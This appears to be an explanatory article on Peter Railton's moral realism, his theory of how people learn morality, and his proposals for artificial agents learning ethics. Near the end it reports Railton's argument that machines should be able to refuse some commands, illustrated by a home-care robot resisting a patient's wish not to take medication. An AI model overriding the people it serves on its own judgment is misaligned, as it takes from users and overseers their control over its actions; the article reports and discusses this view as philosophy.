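# Peter Railton on moral learning and metaethics for artificial agents

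## Who Peter Railton is and how he thinks moral knowledge is possible

Peter Railton (born 1950) is an American moral philosopher who argues that people acquire ethical competence largely through experience, and that artificial agents could do the same. He studied at Harvard and completed a Princeton doctorate on explanation in 1980, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. He began teaching at the University of Michigan in 1979 and is now an emeritus professor there. He set out his view of moral knowledge in *Moral Realism* (1986), which is also the first chapter of his collected essays, *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003). In later years he has worked with psychologists, cognitive scientists and neuroscientists, according to his biography in the University of Oxford's *2022 Annual Uehiro Lectures in Practical Ethics (Lecture 3)* (2022). He co-wrote *Homo Prospectus* (2016) with Martin Seligman,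 Roy Baumeister and Chandra Sripada.

His question belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean, what would make them true and how anyone could know them. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. Ethical naturalists hold that ordinary features of the natural world realize value and that people know value through experience. Railton is both a realist and a naturalist. He also accepts supervenience, the claim that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If lying to one patient was wrong and lying to another was not, something else about the two cases must differ. Most of his opponents also accept supervenience.

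### What is good for a person

Railton wants to show that moral concepts could serve their usual functions within an empirical theory, and then to ask the moral sceptic for an equally plausible alternative. He does not try to refute the sceptic, just as most philosophers of science do not try to refute someone who doubts the external world.

The familiar argument against this, which Railton takes from A. J. Ayer, is that two people with different ultimate values can still disagree after all the evidence is in. Railton answers that if reasoning is only finding means to one's ends, science is in the same position, because what a person has reason to believe then also depends on those ends. David Hume's version is harder to answer. Hume thought that moral facts, if there were any, would give every rational being a reason to act. Railton denies this, using Hume's own example of the "sensible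 knave", who understands justice perfectly well and can tell just institutions from ones that merely look just, but does not care. The knave's judgments about justice are true, but they give him no reason to be just.

Railton then makes a positive argument, modeled on the usual argument for an external world. People posit such a world because it explains why experience is stable and why plans fail in ways nobody expected. Positing facts about value could be justified in the same way if those facts exist whatever anyone thinks of them (independence) and people interact with them in ways that shape thought and action (feedback).

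Railton starts with what is good for an individual, apart from morality. He imagines A+, a version of a person A who has complete and vivid knowledge of his own constitution, history and circumstances, and who reasons without defects. A's good depends on what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to be in A's position. Railton doesn't rely on A's actual desires because people often want things out of ignorance or confusion. Nor does he rely on what A+ wants for himself, because their needs may differ. For example, A+ has no use for more information, which A may need badly.

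Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk will make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows this, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are in Lonnie's objective interest. Railton defines something as good for a person, in a nonmoral sense, exactly when it would serve one of that person's objective interests. Facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings make it true that clear fluids are good for him. Lonnie-Plus is only a device for picking out those facts, and he would recommend clear fluids because Lonnie needs them. *Realism Moral* (2014), a reference article, recounts that other naturalists have identified value with simpler things, such as being pleasant or being preferred.

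Lonnie gets feedback when he drinks the milk and feels worse. Later he happens on a shop selling 7-Up, drinks several bottles because the taste is familiar, and wakes up better. After a few more such trips he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill, though he may never learn why they help. Railton thinks that people's wants often move towards their interests in this way. He admits that the mechanism is unreliable, because a person can live a whole life without noticing a fundamental interest, and a culture can instil wants that harm the people who have them. He still uses it to predict that people usually judge their own interests better than outsiders do, and that they agree most where they are most alike and where trial and error works well. He leaves it open whether these predictions are correct.

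Critics have objected to the idealized adviser. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that such an approach is unworkable. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, focuses on things that are good in themselves. He imagines a man named David who does not know about a music festival near his flat, and asks why the idealized David would want him to go. If only the idealized David could say, the account rests on an unexplained preference and is circular. If the reason is David's present tastes, his good depends on his state of mind. If the reason is tastes that only the idealized David has, they seem to have no bearing on the good of a man whom the festival would bore. Railton has a reply to the last two objections. He never required that a person's good be independent of psychology, only of opinions about what is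 good, and he counts a person's ability to acquire new tastes among the relevant facts. He leaves unsettled how far that ability should count when David could learn to love music but has not.

### From a person's good to moral rightness

Moral assessment concerns conduct that affects more than one person's interests, and it does not automatically favour the strongest party. Railton therefore equates moral rightness with what is rational from a social point of view. An action or institution is right to the degree that it approaches what people would rationally approve if they counted the interests of everyone affected equally and had full and vivid information. Since he understands rationality as the efficient pursuit of ends, this amounts to a moral theory based on maximizing total benefit across people. He distinguishes it from classical utilitarianism because he does not assume that a single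 good, such as happiness, underlies all interests. He does make what he calls the rather strong assumption that one can compare how much different people's interests matter to them.

Railton thinks a fact about what ought to be so can explain an event. In his example, a roof collapses under heavy snow because the rafters ought to have been two-by-eights for that much snow and the builder used two-by-sixes. The explanation works because builders share the goal of making roofs that hold, and snow brings down the roofs that don't meet it.

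Railton thinks a social order that heavily discounts one group's interests has a potential for unrest, somewhat as a weak roof has a potential to collapse. Repression, dispersal or upbringing may keep the unrest from appearing. It may show first as alienation or falling morale, while everyone still believes the society is just, so beliefs about justice cannot fully explain it. When unrest does break out, it pushes norms towards giving the group's interests more weight. Railton mentions the rebellions against feudal estates and the movements for suffrage and collective bargaining. He also expects people to agree earlier and more firmly about theft, aggression and broken promises, where almost anyone can hurt almost anyone, than about slavery or caste, where one group has much more power.

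None of this guarantees progress. Railton himself points out that New World plantation slavery arose late in history and lasted for centuries, and he calls his historical sketches one-sided and simple-minded. He also accepts that a person can have a moral duty but no reason, given their own ends, to carry it out. He compares this to logic, where holding two contradictory beliefs is a fault even if they are buried among trivial memories and the person has no good reason to look for them.

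In *Two Kinds of Naturalism in Ethics*, the philosopher Sinclair (2006) tests Railton's account against Railton's own requirement that moral properties explain things in their own right. One such explanation would be that an imaginary country, Arcadia, is unstable because its institutions are wrong. Railton defines wrong institutions as those that impartial, rational and fully informed judges would disapprove of. If wrongness is the tendency to draw that disapproval, the explanation appeals to judges who hardly ever exist, and their hypothetical disapproval cannot make a country unstable. If wrongness is whatever underlying feature would draw the disapproval, the features may have nothing else in common from case to case, so we cannot infer anything about an institution's likely effects from the fact that it is wrong.

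Railton's candidate for a common feature is the discounting of some group's interests, and Sinclair tries three readings of it:

- Discounting might mean leaving interests unsatisfied. That does breed unrest, but it is not always wrong, since sometimes no arrangement can satisfy everyone.
- It might mean failing to count interests equally. That is plausibly wrong, but a rich country whose lawmakers consult only high earners could still happen to satisfy everybody, and then it would be calm.
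- It might mean both together. In that case the frustration does all the causal work, because people whose needs go unmet are no calmer for knowing that the government considered them.

This is a serious objection. Railton can reply that useful generalizations in the social sciences have exceptions, which somewhat weakens the first two readings, but he has no obvious answer to the third. Sinclair suggests that he keep the definitions and drop the demand that wrongness explain social events. Moral facts would then explain only moral beliefs, as when someone comes to think an act is right because it is right and they have realized this. That may be enough for an account of moral learning. Unrest would still be evidence of frustrated interests, which are among the things people have to weigh when making moral judgments.

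### Value as mattering

Railton returned to these questions in an interview with Lucas Perry, *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems*, published on 18 August 2020 as an episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast on AI alignment. He starts from the idea of mattering. In a universe of rocks nothing would be good or bad, because nothing would matter to the rocks. Once there are creatures that need food or avoid pain, events can go better or worse for them, and that is enough for value to exist. The 1986 paper dealt only with human value, but in the interview Railton's examples include laboratory rats, to which company, exercise and nest-building matter.

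The value lies in a relation between a subject and a state of affairs. For example, people enjoy the painful burn of hot sauce or hard exercise, but the same kind of sensation is part of suffering in other situations.

Railton uses the concept of an organism to explain how value can depend on nature without being definable in natural terms. Biologists understand organisms through functions such as metabolism and reproduction. A living thing could be made of carbon or perhaps of silicon, so no description in particle physics captures what "organism" means. Yet every organism is a physical system, and biologists long ago gave up looking for a special life force. He thinks natural facts likewise suffice for value, even though moral concepts contain an idea of "ought" that purely descriptive language leaves out. This view is compatible with the definitions of goodness and rightness in natural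 terms that he proposed in 1986. He offered those definitions as tools for building a theory, and he conceded that a reader could always still ask whether something that met the definition was really good.

Perry doubted that this is realism. The realists he had in mind locate badness in the intrinsic quality of suffering, and he suspected that higher-level concepts are lossy shorthand for what fundamental forces do. Railton replied that biologists are realists about organisms even though physics has no such category. He argued that self-replicating silicon creatures on another planet would show population dynamics much like those on Earth, and that someone who knew only the physics would miss this regularity. He added that pain was bad for the first animals that felt it, long before anyone had the concept "bad". His reply answers the charge that higher-level facts are fictions. It does less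 to show that moral concepts resemble biological ones in the way that matters, because population biology has laws and Sinclair objects that wrongness has none.

Perry also holds that only conscious states can be good or bad. He could not see why a preference, which might be just a feature of some computation, should create value, or why anyone should respect it after its owner dies. Railton answered with Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies endless pleasant experience. Railton would not plug in, because he values actual engagement with people and the world. He also wants his children to have meaningful lives after his death, which is different from wanting the satisfaction of thinking that they will.

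These cases support the claim that conscious creatures value things other than conscious states. They do not show whether anything could matter to a creature without consciousness. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Railton says he doubts consciousness is essential, but he presents this as one position among many and gives little argument for it.

Railton admitted, when pressed, that he cannot prove anyone should accept his starting point. He can list what a concept of value ought to do, such as guide action, motivate those who grasp it and apply to the things people ordinarily count as valuable, and he can argue that mattering meets these requirements. But he cannot show that someone who used a rival concept, which he named "calue", would be mistaken. He thinks the same is true of knowledge and an invented rival, "shmowledge". In his view, a concept is not arbitrary if its users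 are prepared to give it up when it turns out to be confused or doesn't fit the clear cases.

### Parfit, Singer and knowledge without experience

The British philosopher Derek Parfit, author of *On What Matters*, was a non-naturalist who held that normative truths are irreducible to natural ones, and that otherwise nothing would matter. Railton had thought Parfit was adding strange entities to the world. By Railton's account, when the two discussed it, Parfit was content to say that natural features make pain bad and that only the concept of badness is non-natural. Parfit had pictured defenders of rival moral theories as climbers on different sides of one mountain. Railton told him that the two of them were also climbing one mountain from different sides in metaethics, and Parfit agreed.

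The reviewer of *On What Matters, Volume III* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews is more cautious about how much Parfit and Railton settled. Parfit wanted Railton to distinguish the property of rightness from the natural property that makes acts right. Railton did not object to distinguishing properties this finely, as long as nobody treated the additional ones as extra things in the world. The reviewer thinks this lets each man nearly endorse the other's words without fully resolving what moral terms refer to. Many other philosophers still regard naturalism and non-naturalism as real alternatives.

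The remaining dispute was about moral knowledge. Parfit and Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher, thought that people can know basic moral truths a priori, by reflection alone, through what they called rational intuition. Railton thinks that moral inquirers begin with assumptions, such as that pain is bad, and revise them through experience and argument, as scientists do. He sees intuition as learned understanding, more like a speaker's sense of grammar. He does not expect the difference to matter much in practice, and he says that Singer's moral conclusions are close to his own, but it would matter in designing a machine. As Perry observed, if Singer is right, a sufficiently rational system might grasp moral axioms as it grasps mathematical ones. On Railton's view, the system would have to learn morality through experience and argument.

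### Why it bears on alignment

Value alignment is the project of making AI systems act in accordance with human values or with justified values. Railton told the Future of Life Institute that many people approach it suspecting that value is purely subjective and that the task therefore has no clear target. A designer might fall back on the population's average opinion, but that has changed a great deal in 200 or 300 years, and people regard some of the changes as improvements and expect to need more. Criticizing and correcting opinion is part of moral practice, so a machine that only sampled opinions would miss part of what it was supposed to learn. Perry added that choosing the average is already a moral choice. Humans also have no single value system to give machines, and Railton would rather enable machines to learn the most justified one.

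He does not try to derive that justification from nothing, because nobody can prove that they have knowledge without presupposing some. People still judge methods of inquiry by whether they produce working science and technology, and he would judge moral practices by whether they solve problems between people. For example, supporters of a cooperative arrangement that leaves every party better off can defend it without appealing to anyone's private interest.

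Railton readily says that little of this requires his own metaethics. Kantians and pragmatists such as John Dewey could agree with it too. Nearly all moral theorists want like cases treated alike and impartial concern for those affected, and most give weight to reciprocity and to treating people as more than means. So even if Sinclair is right about Railton's 1986 work, the case for machines would largely survive, though it is incompatible with outright scepticism.

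The same breadth underlies his advice on design. Statisticians disagree about whether Bayesian methods or the standard methods of social science handle evidence best, but engineers don't wait for them to agree before building robots. A sensible engineer builds a robot whose conclusions would look reasonable by either standard and avoids the extreme commitments of either school. Railton recommends the same approach in ethics, where he thinks there is a good chance that his own moral and metaethical views are wrong. A machine should rely on what well-supported theories agree on rather than depend on one of them being true.

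Keeping to the overlap between respectable theories is a persuasive way to guard against a bad theory. It helps less where those theories conflict, as they do over harming one person to save several. In such cases, a machine that kept to the overlap would have to defer to someone or do nothing. The approach is also in tension with Railton's case against averaging opinions, since the theories that educated people found respectable in 1750 overlapped too, and some of what they agreed on was wrong. Railton's remedy is to treat the overlap as provisional. He wants systems to have some firm core convictions, reasonable methods for revising the rest, and a readiness to learn. He hopes that artificial intelligence will correct some human views in ethics, as it may in cosmology or medicine.

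## How people learn morality, on Railton's account

If people know moral truths through experience, some process must turn that experience into knowledge. Railton began to describe such a process in *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014). The title plays on "The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail", a 2001 article by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who thinks that gut reactions produce most moral judgments and that reasoning mostly supplies justifications afterwards. According to Lacewing, Haidt uses "moral intuition" to mean a moral judgment that suddenly comes to mind, together with a feeling of liking or dislike, without the person being aware of having weighed any evidence.

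Haidt's best-known evidence is a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most of Haidt's subjects said this was wrong. They often cited birth defects or psychological harm, which the story seems to rule out, and some kept their verdict while admitting they had no convincing reason for it. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding, and he traces it to a disgust reaction that evolved because incest threatened reproduction in small groups. The example is powerful because losing their stated reasons should have made people less confident in their verdict if those reasons had produced it. Haidt also applies the idea to politics, and according to Minozzi and Neblo (2025), he holds that reason evolved as a tool of rhetoric.

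### Affect as a learning system

Railton agrees that moral intuitions come largely from affect, meaning the brain's systems for feeling and evaluating, but he thinks these systems learn what is valuable or risky and keep revising their estimates, rather than working by fixed reflexes. In *Moral Learning* (2017) he cites single-neuron recordings in monkeys, which suggest that the brain tracks the size of a reward separately from its risk and combines the two when the animal chooses. When an outcome is better or worse than expected, an error signal corrects the estimate. Similar signals respond to money and to other people's trustworthiness.

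On this view, an intuition is the part of a much larger body of learned understanding that a person notices. In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, the psychologist Joshua Greene (2017) retells Railton's main example from the 2014 article. A defence lawyer has strong evidence on her side, but she increasingly feels that her detached style is losing the jury. She abandons that style, speaks from conviction and wins. Her feeling drew on years of dealing with people, and she thought about it before acting on it. Railton invented the example, so it illustrates his view but isn't evidence for it.

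Railton answers Haidt by changing the story. Janet and Matt, also brother and sister on holiday, decide it would be fun to play Russian roulette. Neither is hurt, and they feel closer afterwards. Everyone can see this was still wrong because it was reckless. Railton thinks Julie and Mark were reckless too, so the subjects who mentioned psychological harm may have been pointing to a real risk.

That is a fair reply to the charge that the subjects were inventing reasons, but it doesn't explain why they found the reason so hard to defend, when anyone can say what is wrong with Russian roulette. Greene also thinks that people's aversion to incest comes more from evolution and culture than from personal experience, which makes the case a poor example of individual learning.

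### Simulating possible futures

In *Homo Prospectus* (2016), Railton and his three co-authors propose that minds guide action by simulating possible futures, a process they call prospection. Railton gave a lecture with the same title that year. Blumenthal-Barby reports in *In Defense of Intuition* that the lecture's main aim was to counter the distrust of intuition in the social sciences.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from rats. A rat that has explored a maze forms a map of it in its brain. When the rat approaches a fork, activity in the map briefly runs ahead down each path. If the rat chooses one and does not hear the click of the food tray, activity can spread down the other arm, and the rat turns round. While the rat rests, its brain replays routes through the maze, including some in directions it never travelled, and begins to assemble new shortcuts. Railton argues that an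 animal acting only from habit would not do this.

Rats map a maze both from their own position and as a layout that stays the same wherever they are. Railton thinks people also build non-egocentric representations of social life, which model a situation independently of their own position or interests. Someone who can represent how an act would affect everyone involved already has part of what moral judgment requires.

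Brain imaging gives some support to the idea that moral judgment relies on general abilities rather than a special moral faculty. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, cites reviews that link moral judgment to the default network, a group of brain regions that people also use to remember events, imagine scenes and work out what others are thinking. However, he considers it much too early for a definite picture.

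### What children learn, and when

To say that children learn morality, Railton needs a test of what counts as moral. He again relies on what most moral theories share, and looks for judgments that are impartial, general, consistent and independent of anyone's authority. These judgments must also guide thought and action, and treat harm and benefit to other people as mattering in themselves.

He then borrows Hume's argument that rules do not apply themselves. A child with a rule against harm, whether inborn or from her parents, would still have to recognize which events around her were harms. If she needed a second rule for that, she would need a third to apply the second. So some learning from experience has to come before any rule is useful.

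The 2020 chapter describes how this learning could start. Infants are curious, so a failed expectation bothers them even when it doesn't affect their interests, and they pay more attention. They also trust their senses and memory by default. An infant could not test her eyesight without using it, so if she waited for proof she would never learn anything. Similarly, if she trusted nobody until they had proved reliable, she would miss the interactions that show who is reliable. Her trust becomes more selective as she gets more evidence.

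A child has to model the minds of the people around her to predict what they will do. Children first grasp that others may want different things from them, then that others may hold different beliefs, see different things, believe something false and, last, hide what they feel. A child also predicts people better if she doesn't evaluate them only by how they treat her. Railton points out that even a child whom an adult currently favours benefits from noticing the favouritism, because favourites change. By the age of three or four, children watch how adults treat other people and use this to decide whom to believe about a new word or a hidden object.

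Toddlers also help people without being asked. In a 2006 study that Railton cites, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello had an adult stranger struggle with simple tasks in front of 18-month-olds, for example by dropping something out of reach. Most of the children helped at least once, with no reward or encouragement. They therefore weren't helping for an immediate reward, but many children that age have often been thanked for helping at home.

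To illustrate young children's independence, Railton described to the Future of Life Institute a class of three- or four-year-olds with a substitute teacher. They will raise their hands before speaking if she tells them to, but they refuse if she tells them to jab the next child with a pencil when they want to speak. When asked why, they say it would hurt the other child, rather than that the class doesn't do things that way. The example draws on work by Judith Smetana and Elliot Turiel, who found that children of about this age treat harming someone as more serious than breaking a social rule, and as wrong whatever the person in charge says. From about the age of six, a few children in meat-eating families even refuse meat, and they cite animal suffering more often than children from vegetarian families do.

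These children are clearly not just obeying adults or copying their families, but it is less clear that they worked out the importance of harm for themselves. Parents may never explain the difference between morality and convention, but they react differently when a child hits someone than when he eats with his fingers.

The evidence about younger infants is weaker. Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed them a puppet struggling to climb a hill while a second puppet helped it up or a third pushed it down. Infants as young as four to six months seemed to prefer the helper, and at eight months they preferred a puppet that hindered a hinderer. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues later repeated the hill experiment in 37 laboratories with infants aged roughly five to ten months, and about 49% chose the helper, which is no better than chance. This result removes some of Railton's evidence. It is a bigger problem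 for the view that the preference is innate, which Hamlin has defended, because Railton can accept that children acquire it later.

### Trolley cases in the classroom

Railton's evidence about adults comes partly from polls he ran in his ethics lectures at Michigan, where students answered anonymously on keypads. The polls concern trolley problems, in which someone can save five people by causing the death of one. In Switch, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless you pull a lever that sends it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In Footbridge, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. About 80% of students say one should pull the lever, and about 75% say one should not push the man.

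Greene attributes the difference to two kinds of mental process. The thought of killing someone with one's own muscles sets off a fast, strong negative feeling, which usually overrides the slower calculation that five lives outweigh one. The thought of pulling a lever sets off no such feeling. He and his colleagues found more activity in brain areas linked to emotion when people considered cases like Footbridge. They also found that giving people a second task at the same time interfered specifically with cost-benefit judgments.

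Fiery Cushman, another psychologist, has restated this as a theory of learning. In model-based learning, a person works out what an action will lead to. In model-free learning, the action itself acquires a good or bad value from its past results. Railton illustrates the second kind with his habit of flipping the light switch on the cellar stairs, even when he is going down to replace the dead bulb. Cushman thinks violent shoving also has a stored value, a very negative one that people feel even when shoving would save five lives. In support, he and his colleagues found that people dislike pointing a fake gun at an experimenter's face and pulling the trigger, though they know it is harmless.

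Railton devised further cases to test these explanations:

- **Beckon.** A large man across the track cannot see the trolley coming. If you beckon to him, he will step onto the track and die, and his body will stop the trolley before it reaches the five.
- **Wave.** If you wave the five workers to one side, they will step off the track. Another worker, standing beside the track, will also see you wave, step onto it and die.
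- **Bus.** A suicide bomber is about to board a crowded bus as you and a large man get off. If you shove the man into the bomber, both will die on the pavement and the passengers will live.

Over the years, 60 to 70% of students have said that one should not beckon, while 70 to 90% have said that one should wave. Railton also asked students whether they would trust a roommate or friend more, less or the same after learning that the person had acted this way. The table shows results from one class, in which 33 to 45 students answered each question.

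| Case | Should act | Trust more | Trust the same | Trust less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 85% | 26% | 56% | 18% |
| Wave | 87% | 20% | 68% | 13% |
| Footbridge | 41% | 0% | 21% | 78% |
| Beckon | 42% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| Bus | 70% | 41% | 39% | 20% |

The answers about trust follow the same pattern as the moral verdicts, with Switch matching Wave and Footbridge matching Beckon. When Railton asked students how they would feel approaching the dead person's family, they mostly expected regret and guilt in Switch and Wave, but regret and shame in Footbridge and Beckon. He infers that they were simulating the whole situation, including what sort of person could do such a thing. Luring a man to his death by relying on his trust seems to take the same callousness as pushing him. In Bus, everyone is under threat, and the push looks more like group self-defence.

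In this class, 41% of students said that one should push the man in Footbridge, but nobody said they would trust a pusher more. Some students probably distrusted people for doing what they themselves had recommended, so thinking the act was wrong may not fully explain the distrust.

Railton says these polls are "hardly controlled experiments" and treats them as only suggestive. Students saw the results of earlier polls, and hearing several cases together may have encouraged them to be consistent. In the class shown above, about 22 of 38 students were against beckoning, a majority that could easily be due to chance, but the gap between Beckon and Wave is far too large to be explained that way.

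The results count against muscular force as the explanation, since most students object in Beckon, which involves no force, and approve in Bus, which involves a violent push. They are less of a problem for Cushman's account, which attaches stored values to actions in particular situations, so luring people into danger could have acquired its own bad value. Greene suggests that the push in Bus may set off the same alarm as in Footbridge, but in a context that makes it easy to override.

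Railton also argues that a stored value should fade once it stops being useful, as his cellar habit would if the light stayed broken for weeks, yet philosophers who have studied Footbridge for years still find pushing troubling. I think this argument fails, because a stored value changes through new results, and these philosophers have not experienced good results from pushing anyone.

Railton's own explanation would be stronger if people who approve of pushing were less trustworthy. He cites several studies in which they scored higher on measures of psychopathy and lower on empathy or altruism. But a person may approve of pushing because she cares a lot about saving the five or because she has little aversion to killing the one, and a yes-or-no answer does not distinguish the two. In a 2018 paper that Railton cites as a qualification, Paul Conway and colleagues separated these tendencies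 statistically and concluded that such verdicts do reflect concern for the greater good. The students' distrust may therefore be right on average but wrong about many individuals. Even justified distrust would not show that pushing is wrong, since a callous person can sometimes do the right thing.

### Self-driving cars

Railton has also asked students how to program a self-driving car that is about to hit five pedestrians. Between 70 and 80% consistently approve of making it swerve and kill one pedestrian on a side walkway. When he first asked whether it should swerve into a wall and kill its passenger, 35% approved, but approval rose to 65% over several years. His explanation is that a program has no character for anyone to distrust, so students come to think about which general rule would be best.

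A similar change happened within a single term. At first, 38% of students approved of sacrificing the passenger. Railton then asked whose point of view they had taken, and 66% said that of someone in the car. After they saw this result, approval rose to 57%, and a week later it was 63%. This suggests a simpler explanation, that students had been favouring themselves and stopped when they noticed. That supports his claim that people can learn to judge non-egocentrically, but gives little support to his claim that they are judging character.

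Railton also overstates the contrast with Footbridge. By the end of one recent term, 56% of his students approved of pushing the man, compared with 41% who initially approved in the class shown in the table.

### Innate grammar and the limits of learning

People in many cultures judge Switch and Footbridge differently, apparently without being taught to, and few can explain why. Marc Hauser, John Mikhail and others have therefore proposed that humans have an innate moral grammar, much as some linguists think children have an innate grammar for language. They reason that if children know more than their experience could have taught them, some of that knowledge must be innate.

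Railton replies that infants have more evidence to learn from than this argument assumes. By eight months, for example, they can use the statistics of overheard speech to pick out words. People everywhere also face similar problems, such as limiting violence and sharing scarce goods, so they could learn similar moral lessons without sharing an innate rule. He accepts that some starting dispositions are unlearned, so the dispute is about how much else is unlearned.

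Beckon and Wave do not show whether people rely on an innate rule against using a person as a means. Such a rule would also forbid beckoning and allow waving, because the man in Wave dies as a side effect. Loop is harder to reconcile with the rule. In this case, the sidetrack leads back to the five workers, and the trolley stops only because it hits a large man on the way. He is a means of saving them, yet about 80% of students would pull the lever. This result is not decisive either, since Railton notes that the order in which people hear the cases may affect their answers to Loop.

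Greene once suggested that the reaction to pushing was innate, but he now thinks learning plays the dominant role. He still disagrees with Railton about how far to trust what people learn. Good intuitions require representative examples and feedback that matches the learner's own values. Greene thinks everyday life usually provides both for problems within a group, such as lying and stealing, but not for conflicts between groups, where each side rewards its own members for sharing its views. He imagines Railton's lawyer facing a prosecutor who has even better intuitions about the jury and uses them to stir up its racial prejudice, which sends an innocent man to prison.

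Railton conceded in 2014 that "statistical learning and empathy are not magic" and that biased experience produces biased responses, but he thinks better experience can correct them. His main example is the rapid change in attitudes to gay people after many heterosexuals discovered that they had gay friends and colleagues. Greene replies that this case may be unusual, because gay people are born into hostile families and communities as well as friendly ones, while a White couple with strong racial biases will not unexpectedly find that their child is Black.

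Greene also uses the comparison with language to argue against Railton. If the rules of English grammar changed overnight, sentences that followed the new rules would still sound wrong, however sophisticated the learning behind that reaction. Moral intuitions could be just as slow to adjust to an unusual case, even if they come from a detailed unconscious model. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, an article in the Australasian Journal of Philosophy, makes the related argument that philosophers who rely on an intuition still need to say why it is trustworthy, and that a sophisticated learning process is not enough.

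Railton thinks people can pool their experience and reduce some of its biases by comparing their intuitions and discussing where those intuitions came from. Greene wants moral philosophers to do much the same with the help of psychology, but he expects more of the intuitions to fail scrutiny than Railton does.

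## How artificial agents might learn ethics

If people acquire ethical competence through general learning abilities, a machine with similar abilities might acquire it too. Railton argued this in "Machine Morality: Building or Learning?", a talk he gave on 14 October 2016 at a New York University conference on the ethics of artificial intelligence (NYU 2016). He wanted people to ask how to build robots that can learn ethics, rather than the usual question of how to build ethics into them. He also wanted them to ask what starting assumptions such robots would need, and what experience would make their moral judgments more reliable. He thought full moral learning by machines might be a long way off, but that machines were already acting independently enough to need some of it.

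The talk grew into the 2020 chapter *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, in which Railton added an account of how cooperation makes learning possible and argued that machines should be able to refuse some commands. He gave the Uehiro Lectures in May 2022, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *2022 Lectures* (2022). In them, he treated AI systems as a new population of agents that must find terms for living with people and with one another. Kiener, in *Peter Railton’s Uehiro Lectures 2022*, reports that his main concern was the partly intelligent systems already in use, rather than a future superintelligence. In the University of Oxford's abstract for the series, he also asked how people might foster moral development in AI systems, and perhaps in themselves. By March 2026, when he lectured at the University of Delaware, he was stressing the risk that artificial agents would escape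 human control.

### Competence without full moral agency

In his first Oxford lecture, Railton said he was looking for a functional competence. A machine with this competence would reliably detect ethically relevant features, including ones that nobody mentioned when assigning its task, and respond to them appropriately. He compared this to conversation, where engineers can try to build a machine that tells sincere speakers from deceptive ones, chooses relevant replies and corrects its own mistakes without settling whether it fully understands language. Full moral agency might require much more, such as self-consciousness and moral emotions.

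He makes the same point in the chapter with a line of French verse, "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" A translation program doesn't need to feel nostalgia to choose "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" over "Where are the snows of previous years?"

Railton proposes a direction for research into artificial ethical learning, not an engineering design. On how such learning might proceed, he writes, "Here I have no expertise." At the start of the second Oxford lecture, Railton (2022) told his audience to wear a mental hard hat.

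Railton's confidence in learning comes largely from the history of AI. Programmers and chess experts worked for 14 years on Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They gave it a grandmaster's opening moves and adjusted it between games. It could evaluate 200 million moves a second, but it barely won and was no use for anything else. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi. It played millions of games against itself, and its only feedback was which side had won. It rediscovered several classical strategies and found new ones.

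Machine vision followed a similar path. For years, programmers tried to specify the visual features of objects by hand. Then neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units loosely modelled on neurons, learned to identify objects from large collections of images. Their early layers detected edges and their later layers detected combinations of edges, much as the human visual cortex does. Railton infers that this structure doesn't depend only on how human brains happen to be wired. He also cites an experiment in which researchers connected ferrets' optic nerves to the auditory cortex, and the ferrets learned to see with it.

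These cases show that a general-purpose learner can find important features that nobody listed for it. They are less encouraging about ethics, because a learner playing chess finds out who won. Railton acknowledges that social life has no such clear criterion of success and would take far more experience to learn.

### Rules, scores and preferences

Written principles are attractive because anyone can read them before switching the machine on and compare its behaviour with them afterwards. The best-known example is the novelist Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which Railton considers clever and insightful. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm.

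Railton thinks no robot could follow this law. If a household robot lets its owner drive to work, she may have an accident. If it keeps her at home, the confinement harms her, and she could have an accident there too. A medicine helps some people and harms others, so the robot risks breaking the law whether or not it lets her take one.

Better drafting would help with some of this, for example by telling the robot to weigh risks against benefits. Railton's deeper objection is that rules do not apply themselves, for machines any more than for children. The robot would also have to think of possible actions, choose one and notice whether it worked. Similarly, an excellent grammar of Finnish would not enable Railton to speak it. He adds in the chapter that philosophers disagree about the fundamental principles. Even W. D. Ross's list of basic duties, which Railton considers perhaps the closest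 theory to common sense, includes no strict rule for deciding which duty takes priority when two conflict.

This is a strong argument against making principles a machine's whole ethics. Principles could still help a machine that has already learned to apply them, as a grammar book helps someone who speaks some Finnish. Railton allows for this, since he accepts ethical rules as rules of thumb.

With crowdsourcing, designers would not have to write principles. They would collect moral verdicts from a huge number of people, and a machine facing a hard choice would look up how people had scored similar actions. This approach would draw on the kind of intuitive understanding Railton values, and a small group of engineers would not decide what counts as right. Railton agrees that a good model of common moral intuitions would be very valuable, but he asked his Oxford audience whether they would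 entrust driving or nursing to the equivalent of an internet recommendation system. The machine would also have to work out which features of its situation to look up.

Looking up the right features becomes easier as machines get better at describing situations. The problem Railton raised about average opinion in the Future of Life Institute interview is more lasting, because a machine that relied on scores couldn't tell when most people were wrong.

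The most appealing alternative is to have machines do what their users want. This respects people's authority over their own lives and makes it harder for manufacturers to impose their values on customers. Railton's counterexample is a home-care robot that detects signs of depression in a patient who doesn't want to take prescribed medication. Railton thinks the robot can't be a health companion unless it is independent enough to resist that preference. A designer could instead aim at the preferences of the whole population, but then the machine would again be following popular opinion.

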